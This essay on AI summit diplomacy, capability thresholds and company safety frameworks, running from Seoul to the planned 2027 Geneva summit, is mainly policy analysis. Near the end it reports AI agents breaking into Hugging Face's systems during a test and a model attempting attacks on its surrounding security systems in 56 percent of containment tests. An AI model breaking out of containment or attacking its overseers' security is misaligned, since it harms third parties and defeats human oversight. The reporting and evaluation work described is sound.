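Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for regulation, told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was less satisfied. He said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. His account suggests that the organisers and governments kept these subjects out of the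 texts.

### India's case for access first

India presented the summit as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Vaishnaw summarised Prime Minister Narendra Modi's aim as making the technology widely available, using it at scale and opening it to everyone. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) also lists sovereignty as an aim, meaning a country's ability to develop and run AI on its own terms. Vaishnaw said the company pledges put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to the Indian newspaper DT Next.

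About 300,000 people attended the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and a senior official in the technology ministry described this as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Its motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used it, and that she liked how it made welfare and happiness respectable subjects.

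Ravindran made the fullest argument for putting access first. In countries where AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services, he said, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a tiny probability of human extinction. He thought an exclusive focus on safety might have been "a little counterproductive" when the summit came to the Global South. Countries there, he argued, need to deploy AI and can work out the necessary safeguards as they do so.

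He also rejected the view that the summit had neglected safety, and estimated that more than 60 percent of its events and discussions had dealt with it. But the estimate covers "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", a category broad enough to include most of what happened in New Delhi, so it does not show how many sessions were about severe risks. His argument about extinction, like the similar ones after Paris, has little force against the Seoul ministers' weapons example, because densely populated countries with weak health systems would be among the worst affected by an engineered pathogen.

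Some delegates doubted that India was as concerned with the public as its slogans suggested. Mishi Choudhary, a civil liberties and technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions of job losses, power infrastructure and the effect on artists. As in Paris, governments set no limits on these immediate harms either.

By June, Ravindran was more worried about frontier models than the declaration suggests. He and Singh discussed systems that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, which Singh said people would have considered speculative a year earlier. Developers had restricted access to the most capable systems, and only the United States and China controlled them. Ravindran saw this as a problem for India, which needs such models to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before attackers find them.

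This links access to thresholds more closely than the summit did. A developer that limits the release of a model because of what it can do is applying something like a capability threshold. India had no part in setting that threshold, yet it determines which models Indian users can have. Shared thresholds would have given the Indian government a say. Ravindran instead wanted India to seek influence by trying to build frontier models itself and by using access to its large market as leverage in talks with the governments concerned. He admitted that he did not have a good answer.

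### The American position

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said governments could instead buy American chips, computing services and models, keep sensitive data within their borders and build their own systems on top. He defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because AI depends on so many components.

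He backed the offer with several programmes, according to Brookings. The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps would help with deployment, and several American agencies would provide finance. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

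Brookings thinks the United States was able to endorse the declaration because its commitments are voluntary and non-binding, and sees this as a sign of some openness to soft forms of cooperation. India's text kept the references to inclusion that had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris, but reworded them. It refers to affordable access for all countries and to uplifting every section of society. It dropped any support for new international bodies that might one day make rules.

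A text on thresholds could also have been voluntary, as the Seoul plan was. Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national policy. But he objected to governments deciding such matters together, and that objection would apply to any thresholds several governments agreed on, even if the wording was weak.

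Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo more bluntly that companies build frontier systems in the United States, to a small extent in China, and practically nowhere else, so other governments cannot force a global conversation. This explains why the rest of the 90 could not have imposed thresholds on American companies through a summit declaration. They still had some leverage, since a government can set conditions for selling AI in its own market, as the EU does.

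### Advice on thresholds and on access

Thresholds came up at New Delhi through the scientific report that the Seoul ministers had asked for. Yoshua Bengio presented its 2026 edition at the summit. Brookings lists dangerous-capability thresholds among the practical approaches the report covers, along with "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model shows a certain capability. Vaishnaw had mentioned such thresholds favourably in his foreword, but his government's declaration about two weeks later contains neither the thresholds nor a reference to the report.

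The 76 experts who had discussed red lines in London two months before the summit had no more effect on the text. According to Brookings, speakers at the New Delhi panels on safety and evaluation mostly discussed how hard it is to test models that already score at the top of existing benchmarks. That difficulty had also been the main objection to thresholds before the Paris summit a year earlier.

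Other advice to the summit was about access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose Robert Trager had moderated the panels on thresholds in Paris, made recommendations for India in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*. The paper proposed a clause in the final declaration committing signatories to open-weight models, datasets that represent different cultures, and responsible licensing. It also proposed reviews of AI systems after deployment, to collect evidence of harms and benefits in developing countries.

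Governments did not adopt that clause. They wrote that open-source applications, "where appropriate", can help AI systems spread across sectors, but made no commitments on open-weight models. The Oxford proposal was close to India's own priorities and needed no agreed science, so the difficulty of measuring risk cannot explain why governments did not adopt it. A declaration that 90 states could endorse was poorly suited to specific commitments of any kind.

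### Plans for Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Both governments signed the Seoul ministers' statement, so all four governments that have hosted or will host a summit after Seoul had agreed to the threshold plan.

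The official announcements for the 2027 Geneva summit contain nothing about thresholds. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release of 12 August, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead preparations. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the framework as open to new developments, and the office invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to hold events and consultations beforehand. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) had drawn on 55 written submissions by April.

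Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, told an industry forum in Bern in September that the state should do only as much as necessary and that companies should set their own standards for trustworthy AI. He wants the Geneva summit to end with a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, and he does not want to negotiate anything unfinished. He did not mention thresholds, but by most accounts they are still unfinished, which would be a reason to leave them out.

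Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that in early October, members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit. Their motions would instruct the government to work there towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the standards would depend on what the models can do and what effects they have. The motions also ask for support for an international network that would provide shared safety standards and independent evaluation.

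Minimum standards tied to a model's capabilities would in effect be capability thresholds, and the request for them is closer to the Seoul plan than anything else in the preparations for Geneva. In November the Swiss government said it was ready to accept the motions, without giving a reason. The same month it opposed an earlier motion for "international rules for severe AI risks", although it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The government seems willing to work towards standards but reluctant to promise rules. The National Council still had to vote on the cross-party motions, and even if it adopts them, they would bind only Switzerland, the host.

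Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of the National Council who backs the motions, compares the task in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* with the rules for systemically important banks, which regulators have negotiated in Basel for decades. He wants Geneva to play the same role for the most critical AI systems, with an independent Swiss laboratory to test them, because developers now largely test their own models. The comparison fits in one respect, since banking regulators also had to agree on how to measure risk before a shared minimum meant much. It also suggests that the work would take far longer than a two-day summit.

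The guest list for Geneva may help put thresholds on the agenda. Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI, whereas France and India invited heads of state and government, and in Seoul ministers rather than leaders took up thresholds. But the preparatory events have so far followed the New Delhi agenda. At an Indian-Swiss meeting in Bengaluru on 1 December 2026, part of the official run-up to Geneva, participants discussed shared computing resources, secure data exchange and energy-efficient data centres, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership*.

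## The case that governments dropped a commitment

Most critics of the Paris summit complained that governments had ignored the dangers of AI. Some made a narrower complaint, that governments had abandoned work on thresholds they had already agreed to do. The newsletter Transformer came closest to making this second argument in full, first in its article on the leaked draft and then, after the summit, in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The argument has five premises:

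1. In Seoul, governments accepted the task of identifying thresholds for severe risk.
2. The task had a date, because they wanted proposals ready before the French summit.
3. The date passed and governments had produced no proposals.
4. No government explained why, and none set a new date.
5. Meanwhile the risks had grown, which made the work more urgent.

Few of the critics journalists quoted at the time made this argument. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told the newsletter Transformer that the draft was a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul and was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He was mainly worried about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Neither man mentioned thresholds in the remarks that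 Transformer published. The newsletter's own writers pointed out that the draft had no thresholds and no roadmap for developing them, and later concluded that Paris had ignored the Seoul promises "entirely".

The columnist Parmy Olson thought governments should have agreed on thresholds, meaning levels of capability that would trigger further audits, and on a deadline for binding international law. But she presented thresholds as a good idea that the summit had missed, and she mentioned only the companies' promises when she described what Seoul had achieved. In the same column, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" and wanted governments to turn the voluntary commitments into compulsory safety tests.

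Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in his commentary for RUSI, wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Companies and researchers presented safety frameworks and security threats at events that participants had hastily arranged in hotels around Paris. He admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He did not mention the threshold plan either. His article and the quotations above are good evidence that Paris dismayed people who worked on AI safety, but weaker evidence that they thought governments had broken a specific undertaking.

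### How well the premises hold

Whether governments accepted a task depends on the verb in the Seoul text, which was "plan". Transformer began its quotation at "identify thresholds" and supplied its own verb, writing that governments "agreed to" do this. The second article described the plan as "commitments to develop concrete risk thresholds". The law firm Freshfields kept closer to the text in its summary for clients, writing that the signatories had "set the ambition" and "will aim to" develop proposals.

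The ministers had still taken on more than a topic for discussion. In the preamble to their AI Seoul Summit statement, they wrote that they now wanted to focus on "actionable items", and they then named a subject, the partners they would work with and a target date. The first two premises therefore hold if "task" means a declared plan and "date" means a target.

The third premise also holds, since governments published no proposals before Paris. The Centre for Future Generations and the Berkeley researchers had written some, and the ministers had wanted to work with civil society and academia on proposals "for consideration", but there is no public sign that the ministers considered these. Transformer's word "entirely" accurately describes the summit statement but not the whole week, because the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute had held their session on thresholds three days earlier.

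The claim that risks had grown was harder to support in February 2025. Transformer cited "mounting empirical evidence" of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, but relied largely on forecasts by company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected human-level AI by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. Both run companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts, and a forecast about general ability does not show that existing models had become more useful to someone making a weapon. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more careful, writing that nobody has to accept the companies' predictions as a roadmap but that it would be reckless to dismiss them. He pointed to rapid gains over the previous three months on difficult tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

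The premise was plausible when governments met in Paris. It was much better supported when they met in New Delhi a year later, because several companies had by then released models with extra safeguards as a precaution against biological misuse. Campaigners directed most of their anger at the French hosts, but if the premise is correct, governments had less excuse for leaving thresholds out of the New Delhi declaration than out of the Paris one.

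### Whether Seoul created an obligation

The main objection is that nobody can break a plan the way one can break a promise. The ministers used the words "we are committed" only about other subjects. They signed no treaty, and no signatory could accuse another of going back on its word. New governments also often let their predecessors' ambitions lapse, and the governments of the two countries most involved in the plan had changed. The British page announcing the plan now carries a notice that a previous Conservative government published it, and President Biden had left office three weeks before the Paris summit opened.

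One reply is that none of the summit texts has legal force, so they can work only if people expect governments to do roughly what they wrote. If an unmet ambition counts for nothing, it is hard to see why governments published it. The British government relied on this kind of expectation when it dealt with companies. Asked in July 2025 how it would make them honour their Seoul pledges, the minister Feryal Clark answered, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." Those pledges were also voluntary, but the comparison is not exact because the companies' wording was firmer than the ministers'.

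Another reply is that governments described the plan publicly in firmer words than they had signed. The UK government put "commitment" in the title of its press release and wrote that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The day after the summit, the minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament, that "countries agreed to set thresholds" for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. He added that they had agreed to develop proposals for discussion before the French summit. The OECD later repeated the stronger version in its public consultation. Members of Parliament who trusted Bhatti had good reason to expect thresholds.

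This reply is strongest against Britain, which then refused to sign the Paris statement. It does not show that Chile or Rwanda had created any expectations.

The new British government also wanted to build on Seoul. On 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before Paris, it wrote in a parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, 2025) that its planned legislation would build on the voluntary commitments from Seoul and Bletchley by placing binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models. It meant the companies' pledges, though, and did not mention the ministers' plan.

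"Dropped a commitment" therefore overstates what the ministers signed, although it describes fairly well what British ministers told the public they had signed. A weaker criticism still holds. People who announce a plan may change their minds, but they should tell those who have acted on the announcement. The OECD opened a consultation that cited the Seoul plan, and the Centre for Future Generations based a set of recommendations on it. Governments never told them, or anyone else, that the plan had lapsed.

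### What governments answered

Transformer asked the French government about the leaked draft before the summit and got no reply. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a report in the Times that might explain part of the omission. According to the report, the United States had stipulated that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text mentions the UN and AI's energy use, so the hosts did not accept all of these conditions. A passage on chemical weapons would not have breached any of them.

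British ministers, whose government had done the most to publicise the plan, answered several written questions on related subjects.

| Date and minister | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025, Vallance | What did the government think of the Paris declaration, and would it suggest amendments? | It repeated its reasons for not signing and would be an "eager participant" in future summits |
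| 7 March 2025, Clark | Had refusing to sign harmed Britain's reputation? | Britain had worked for a text that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on all parts of it |
| 7 July 2025, Clark | Would companies honour their Seoul pledges? | The government expected them to, and its AI institute was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers |
| 14 January 2026, Narayan | Had the government defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger government action? | Other departments define thresholds for harm in their own fields |

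None of these questions was about what happened to the ministers' plan. The March answer is the most suggestive because it shows that Britain tried to change the text and failed, but Clark did not say which passages it had wanted. The January 2026 question came closest, since it was about a national version of the thresholds the Seoul ministers had wanted to identify together. But it did not mention Seoul, and Narayan did not say whether any such threshold existed.

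The most direct challenge came in the House of Lords on 29 April 2025, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that Britain had signed the Seoul communiqué and hosted Bletchley, and asked whether it was "now going backwards". Vallance, the minister, replied that it was "most certainly not". Clement-Jones had asked about openness, safety and trustworthiness in general, so Vallance did not need to address thresholds.

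He was blunter in the Lords on 23 June 2026, when he asked whether it was time for binding international obligations, since voluntary commitments had "clearly failed to hold either Governments or developers to account". The minister answered a different part of his question, about a Council of Europe convention on AI that Britain has signed but not ratified. She called the convention flexible and said states have broad discretion over how to implement it.

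No government explained the missing proposals in these exchanges, but nobody had asked for an explanation either. This weakens the charge of evasion. It also weakens the idea that such summits work through political expectation, because expectations put little pressure on a government if nobody remembers what it said it would do.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 some of the people who had asked for thresholds before Paris took a similar demand to the United Nations. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had led the work. The Future Society had also helped run the consultation for the Paris summit. *Former Heads of State, Nobel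 Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), their press release, lists more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. By July 2026 more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed.

The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and want the red lines to be operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They ask governments to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to "shared thresholds".

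Several signatories had been involved in the earlier campaigns. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had taken part in the Venice meeting of scientists in 2024. Robert Trager had moderated the panels on thresholds in Paris, and the Centre for Future Generations had proposed interim thresholds. Staff of leading developers signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, but their employers did not sign. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that had joined the Seoul company pledges as Zhipu.ai, signed as an organisation, as did several Chinese research institutes.

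Many of the politicians on the list have left office, such as former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Sitting legislators have also signed, including Clement-Jones and two members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, but no government has.

The demand had changed in several ways since Seoul:

| | Seoul ministers' plan, May 2024 | Global Call, September 2025 |
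|---|---|---|
| Who would act | 27 states and the EU | Governments in general |
| What they would set | Levels of risk that are severe without safeguards | Prohibitions that apply under any circumstances |
| What they would produce | Proposals | An agreement with enforcement |
| Target date | Before the summit of February 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Who would draft the detail | Governments with companies, civil society and academics | "Scientific-diplomatic dialogues" |

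In every row except the last, the signatories asked for more than the ministers had failed to deliver. They asked a larger group of governments, which included China and Russia, and gave them 15 months.

The organisers argue that red lines are more feasible than other rules because they are the minimum that states can agree on. On the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, they give examples without endorsing any. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, impersonating humans, generating sexual images of children, and giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches. Others concern what systems can do, such as the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

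Leaving the list open made it easier for people with different worries to sign. But the organisers, like the Venice scientists, left governments to work out the details. Most of the listed uses are easier to define than a capability, because regulators can forbid an act without measuring a model, but far fewer concern the severe risks the Seoul ministers had in mind.

The organisers also cite the Seoul summit as proof that major companies had accepted the need for red lines, but do not mention that 27 governments had planned to identify thresholds themselves. Campaigners who wanted to hold governments to their word might have been expected to cite that plan.

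### How governments and the UN responded

The British government had to respond in late January 2026, when the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, Clement-Jones told the House that he had joined the Call. He said it included a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, which went further than the organisers, who endorse no particular red line. He cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on substances that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent and wrongly claimed that every country had signed it within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol is still a fair example of rivals agreeing on a shared danger, but it gives little support for a 15-month deadline.

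Several peers doubted that a ban was possible. One argued that the United States would not regulate AI while President Trump was in office and would probably obstruct others. Another worried that a one-sided moratorium would restrict Western countries while North Korea carried on. These objections are weaker against red lines on matters such as helping amateurs make pathogens, because a country gives up little by acting alone.

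The minister did not take up the request for red lines. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to the international network of testing bodies it had coordinated since December. She also said Britain had helped shape two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments can discuss severe risks there, but neither body has the power to impose a limit.

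The Global Dialogue, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026, was the obvious place for governments to take up the Call. In January, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which proposed six outcomes for the Dialogue. They include a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, but not an agreement on red lines. Such a framework would help governments apply limits on capabilities, but the centre expected its programme to take several years, so governments would have missed the Call's deadline even if they had accepted the whole programme.

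Other officials and experts were divided on how much the existing forums had achieved. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) wrote in July that the Paris and New Delhi summits had demonstrated growing international engagement. Their co-authors include Trager and Bengio, who both signed the Call. The paper is much more favourable to the summits than Transformer is, and far more countries did endorse the later texts than the Seoul one, but such engagement does not necessarily lead to limits.

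The clearest support for red lines from inside the UN came from Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, and called for states to agree on international red lines. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits. Türk cannot commit governments to any of this.

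### Where the demand stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, with four weeks left before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the Call's signatories wanted.

One of the organisers' examples shows why some red lines were easier to agree on than others. The ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI is the only item on their list that they describe as a principle the United States and China have already agreed on. Each side keeps control of its own arsenal and gives up little that it wanted. The understanding covers how the two states use AI but doesn't limit what companies in either country may build, so it does little to advance the thresholds the Seoul ministers had planned.

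Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and most countries support work towards a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, and Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November, a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Tegmark complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

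Governments could not agree to start negotiating on a danger they have studied for so long, so the organisers' view that red lines are the easiest rules to agree on looks too optimistic. It may still be right for dangers that no military wants to exploit. The best example is terrorist use of chemical weapons, which the governments that met in Seoul had already singled out.

Three days after the Geneva conference ended, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal from Guterres. That year would end in late November 2027, nearly eleven months after the Call's deadline and five months after the next AI summit. Guterres will not be in office to press for the safeguards, because his term ends on 31 December 2026, the day of the Call's deadline. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and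 colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of his successor as critical for how the UN deals with AI. Marc Rotenberg had also signed the Call.

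## The case that thresholds were set elsewhere, by companies and legislators

The Paris and New Delhi summits produced no thresholds, but companies and legislators wrote some of their own. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, experts appointed by the European Commission finished a code of practice in July 2025, and three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Governments arguably got most of what they wanted in Seoul this way. Most of the leading developers now decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous, test for them, and add safeguards when a model has them.

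The ministers' own wording is the best test of this argument. They planned to identify thresholds as a group of states, together with companies, civil society and academics, and they wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

### What the companies published

The companies came closest to meeting the Paris deadline. All 20 that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had promised to publish a framework by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that predates Nvidia's framework, names eleven that had published one, although xAI's was still a draft. METR counted twelve in March 2025, a few weeks after the summit, and the total had not grown by December.

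IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve. According to a later copy of METR's list, the other six were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. They include all three Chinese companies that had joined the commitments and the only French one, although the promise was due at a summit hosted by France.

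In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul pledges allowed other kinds of threshold, so the three companies without capability thresholds did not necessarily break them. But fewer than half of the 20 companies had defined dangerous capabilities as the ministers had planned to.

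The companies also set different thresholds. The table compares the biological weapons thresholds that METR quoted in December 2025, some of which also cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A novice with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain such weapons and deploy them |
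| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, "High" | Someone with a science or engineering education | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Someone with low skills | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
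| Magic | A non-expert | Make a viable pandemic agent |

Most of these companies also have further levels or conditions, mainly for models that help experts create new weapons. But companies use the same labels differently. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop. OpenAI would probably rate that model "High", because its "Critical" level requires that a model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. A government official therefore could not conclude that two models rated "High" by different companies were equally dangerous.

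Governments gave advice on writing the frameworks. In *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, published by AISI, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain. But each company chose its own levels, so the frameworks partly meet the Seoul timetable but fall well short of being thresholds that states identified together.

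### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI applied its highest threshold for the first time. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area, a capability is High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. A capability is Critical if it would bring a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

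A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the policy committed the company to little and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities. The company had to do so in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026),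 no earlier model had posed a Critical risk under the framework.

Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

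OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, but the company described only a few examples, so its conclusion depended partly on judgement. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

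Because of the decision, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests that included attempts to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on filters and monitoring to catch much of the rest. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the release date as 3 September, two days after the company announced that Astra was Critical.

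OpenAI fixed the threshold in advance, tested the model and added safeguards, as the Seoul companies had said they would. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its governance framework allows for feedback from the American government and the European Commission "where appropriate", but gives neither a veto.

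Two months earlier, a model below the top threshold had already caused real harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. Afterwards the company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August to make the training environment safer. The incident showed a limit of the threshold, because the harm depended on how the model behaved and how well OpenAI had contained it.

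OpenAI then tested for this behaviour directly by giving models extremely hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The Seoul ministers had asked for something similar when they referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, but OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers only capability.

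### How Anthropic changed its rules

Anthropic's 2026 decisions concerned help with chemical and biological weapons, the risk that the ministers had described most fully. The company treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. An earlier version of its policy used different levels, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, so the company's decisions are hard to compare over time.

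METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. METR's December 2025 count of eight companies with conditions for halting development includes Anthropic, based on a policy the company has since replaced.

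Under the Seoul commitments, a company may revise its approach if it explains the change publicly, so Anthropic could weaken its rules without formally leaving the agreement. Ministers could also have weakened an agreed threshold, but only after persuading the other governments.

### The European code of practice

The EU came closest to involving a government in setting thresholds. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts nine months earlier, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They were already drafting when governments met in Paris, but finished five months after the Seoul deadline.

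Under the code, a provider first identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the model with tiers that it has defined for each risk. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and may also cover its propensities or risk estimates. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider must also forecast when a model will exceed the highest tier that its models have reached so far.

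A provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, if necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These consequences are much more definite than anything in the Seoul ministers' statement.

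The code does not set the tiers, however. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees an advantage in making them decide beforehand, because a company then cannot quietly raise its risk tolerance when it wants to release a particular model. This works only if companies don't change their frameworks. A provider may update its framework, with a log of what it changed and why, and a determined company could do this shortly before a release.

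Providers must give the Commission's AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also send the office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission could in principle object to tiers it thinks are too lax. This gives a public authority some say over thresholds, but only after a company has proposed them.

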